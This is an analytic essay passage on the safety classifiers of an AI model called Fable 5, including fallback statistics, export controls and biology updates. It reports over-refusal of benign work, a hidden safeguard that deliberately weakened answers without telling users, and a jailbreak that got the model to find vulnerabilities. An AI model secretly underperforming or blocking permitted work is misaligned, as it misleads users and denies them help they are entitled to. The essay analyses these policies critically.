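Tests contain more difficult technical work than ordinary traffic does, so the higher figures don't reflect a typical user's experience. The 0.01% figure measures only how often the user got no help. An answer from Opus counts as help, so the figure is a poor guide to how often benign users lost access to Fable.

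None of these figures includes people who avoided Fable 5 altogether. Anthropic required every customer to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, to find attacks spread over many requests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this requirement. Such lost use is also a drawback of the safeguards, but it isn't recorded as fallbacks.

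### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at requests for help developing frontier language models, including help with designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic feared that such help would speed up other developers whose models carry similar risks but might lack similar safeguards.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the original description, which said that Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

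In the running example, 0.03% of traffic is 3,000 requests a day. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers. AI companies probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower that percentage, but the overall average is still a poor measure of what they experienced.

The hidden safeguard concerned people using Claude for engineering work on their own models, which they can do without training those models on Claude's answers. The original system card lists distillation, which does involve training on Claude's answers, among the subjects with visible safeguards. Some reports confuse the two safeguards. TechDefused, for example, discusses the hidden restrictions as if they were meant to stop rivals from copying Claude's abilities.

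In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which it said let it release the model sooner with very few false positives. Hiding the safeguard does help, because a threshold that attackers can't easily find needs a smaller safety margin.

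But each hidden false positive can do more damage, because the user may build on a weakened answer without knowing that it was weakened. With a visible fallback, the user knows that a weaker model answered. If a visible fallback does 0.2 units of damage to a benign user and a hidden weak answer does 5, the hidden safeguard must make at most 1/25 as many mistakes to do no more damage overall. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so neither outsiders nor Anthropic could easily check that false positives were rare.

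Early prototypes of the interventions also caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from several AI researchers and policy experts. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, argued that the restriction would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

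Telling users about the safeguard addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not the other two complaints. Howard's is the hardest to dismiss, because Anthropic gains commercially when its rivals progress more slowly. Its estimate of the harm from helping rivals therefore needs more outside scrutiny than its estimate of the harm from malware, which it has no commercial reason to exaggerate.

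According to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company kept the restriction and changed only its response to flagged requests. It warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

### The export controls and the July classifier

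On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. On 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

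If Anthropic's tests are right, those answers gave attackers almost nothing new, and the jailbreak would rate zero on the company's own severity scale. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Tests on simple vulnerabilities can't rule out that the same technique would work on harder ones, which is one reason for caution.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

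According to Anthropic, the new classifier mainly blocked answers that were unlikely to be dangerous. Judged only by the harm it prevented, it may not have been worthwhile. If it sent an extra 0.1% of the running example's requests to Opus, those 10,000 fallbacks would total 2,000 units a day, at 0.2 units each. To offset that, the classifier would have to prevent a harmful answer every two or three days, and it would prevent no harm if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

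But the alternative may have been to keep Fable 5 offline and send all 10 million daily requests to Opus. At the same loss of 0.2 units per request, the total would be 2 million units a day. Most requests would probably lose less than 0.2 units, but even a total a hundred times smaller would exceed the loss from the extra fallbacks. In that case, accepting the classifier to restore the service was reasonable, whether or not it improved safety.

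The 99% figure is a detection rate for one known technique. It doesn't show how well the classifier detects other jailbreaks, or even versions of this one that a determined attacker has modified.

### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing benign uses in detail. They consulted experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

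A developer can reduce fallbacks by deciding that some kinds of request are acceptable, raising the threshold, or improving the classifier so that it separates benign requests from harmful ones more accurately. Anthropic describes all three changes. Its new rules exempted benign uses, its diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more requests, and it says that the classifier became better at recognising subtle differences. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

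The distinction matters because raising the threshold always risks missing more misuse. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 90% of benign biology requests, and Anthropic only raised the threshold until it flagged 13.5%, an 85% reduction. If the classifier were as good as the detector in the running example, with a *d′* of about 4, it would then miss 0.2% of malicious requests. With a *d′* of 2.4, it would miss 9.7%, up from about 0.01% before the change. To reduce flags by the same amount without missing more malicious requests, Anthropic would have had to improve *d′* from 2.4 to about 4.8.

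Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It did not say how often the classifier missed misuse before or after the update, which could matter more than the 85% reduction in fallbacks. Suppose 1% of the running example's requests concern biology. Cutting the fallback rate for these requests from 90% to 13.5% would spare benign users about 76,500 fallbacks a day, worth about $28 million a year at $1 each. If a harmful answer about pathogens costs $3.3 million, the lower of the two middle survey estimates given earlier, nine extra harmful answers a year would outweigh this benefit. At Righetti's central estimate of $100 million, one extra harmful answer every three years would outweigh it.

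The new rules still look like an improvement. Explaining a blood test doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so sending that question to Opus protects nobody. The remaining danger is that someone will disguise a harmful request as a medical or educational one. Testing for this would require comparing the old and new classifiers on the same disguised requests.

In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. But according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, the safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is accurate, the figure doesn't cover benign requests from professional researchers, whose work Anthropic still sends to Opus.

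### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the complaints of November

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them.

Anthropic's announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is different from 60% fewer interventions. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 40 of them to stop people looking for vulnerabilities. Allowing that work would remove 40 interventions, so a better detector would have to remove only 20 of the other 60, or about 33%, to bring the total reduction to 60%.

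According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company widened the safety margin again because the new model was better at cybersecurity. A wider margin would normally cause more false positives, but Anthropic reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, so the company must have improved the detector, narrowed the rules, or both.

The system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, a professional who makes an authorised test attack and gets Opus instead of Fable is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block that kind of work. The user loses as much as if the classifier had made a mistake. A developer should count both mistaken blocks and intended blocks of legitimate work, since a company can otherwise reduce its false-positive rate to zero by declaring that it intended every block.

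Anthropic's current guidance, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers Fable 5.2 and tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback with words they didn't write. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another fallback. One flag can therefore affect a long session, which is another reason not to count each fallback as a single weaker answer.

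Complaints continued in November. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) appears to be the original account of the case Cornelißen reported, in which Claude found a flaw in a developer's own product and its safeguards then stopped the work. The developer says that he also needs to check whether attackers could adapt published exploits to his service, and that Claude blocks this too. He objects to the delay and loss of privacy that verification would have involved.

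Fixing a simple flaw is benign use under Anthropic's published categories, so blocking it would be a mistake by the company's own standards. But adapting an exploit is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block for anyone it has not vetted. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model he used to finish the work, is equally available to attackers.
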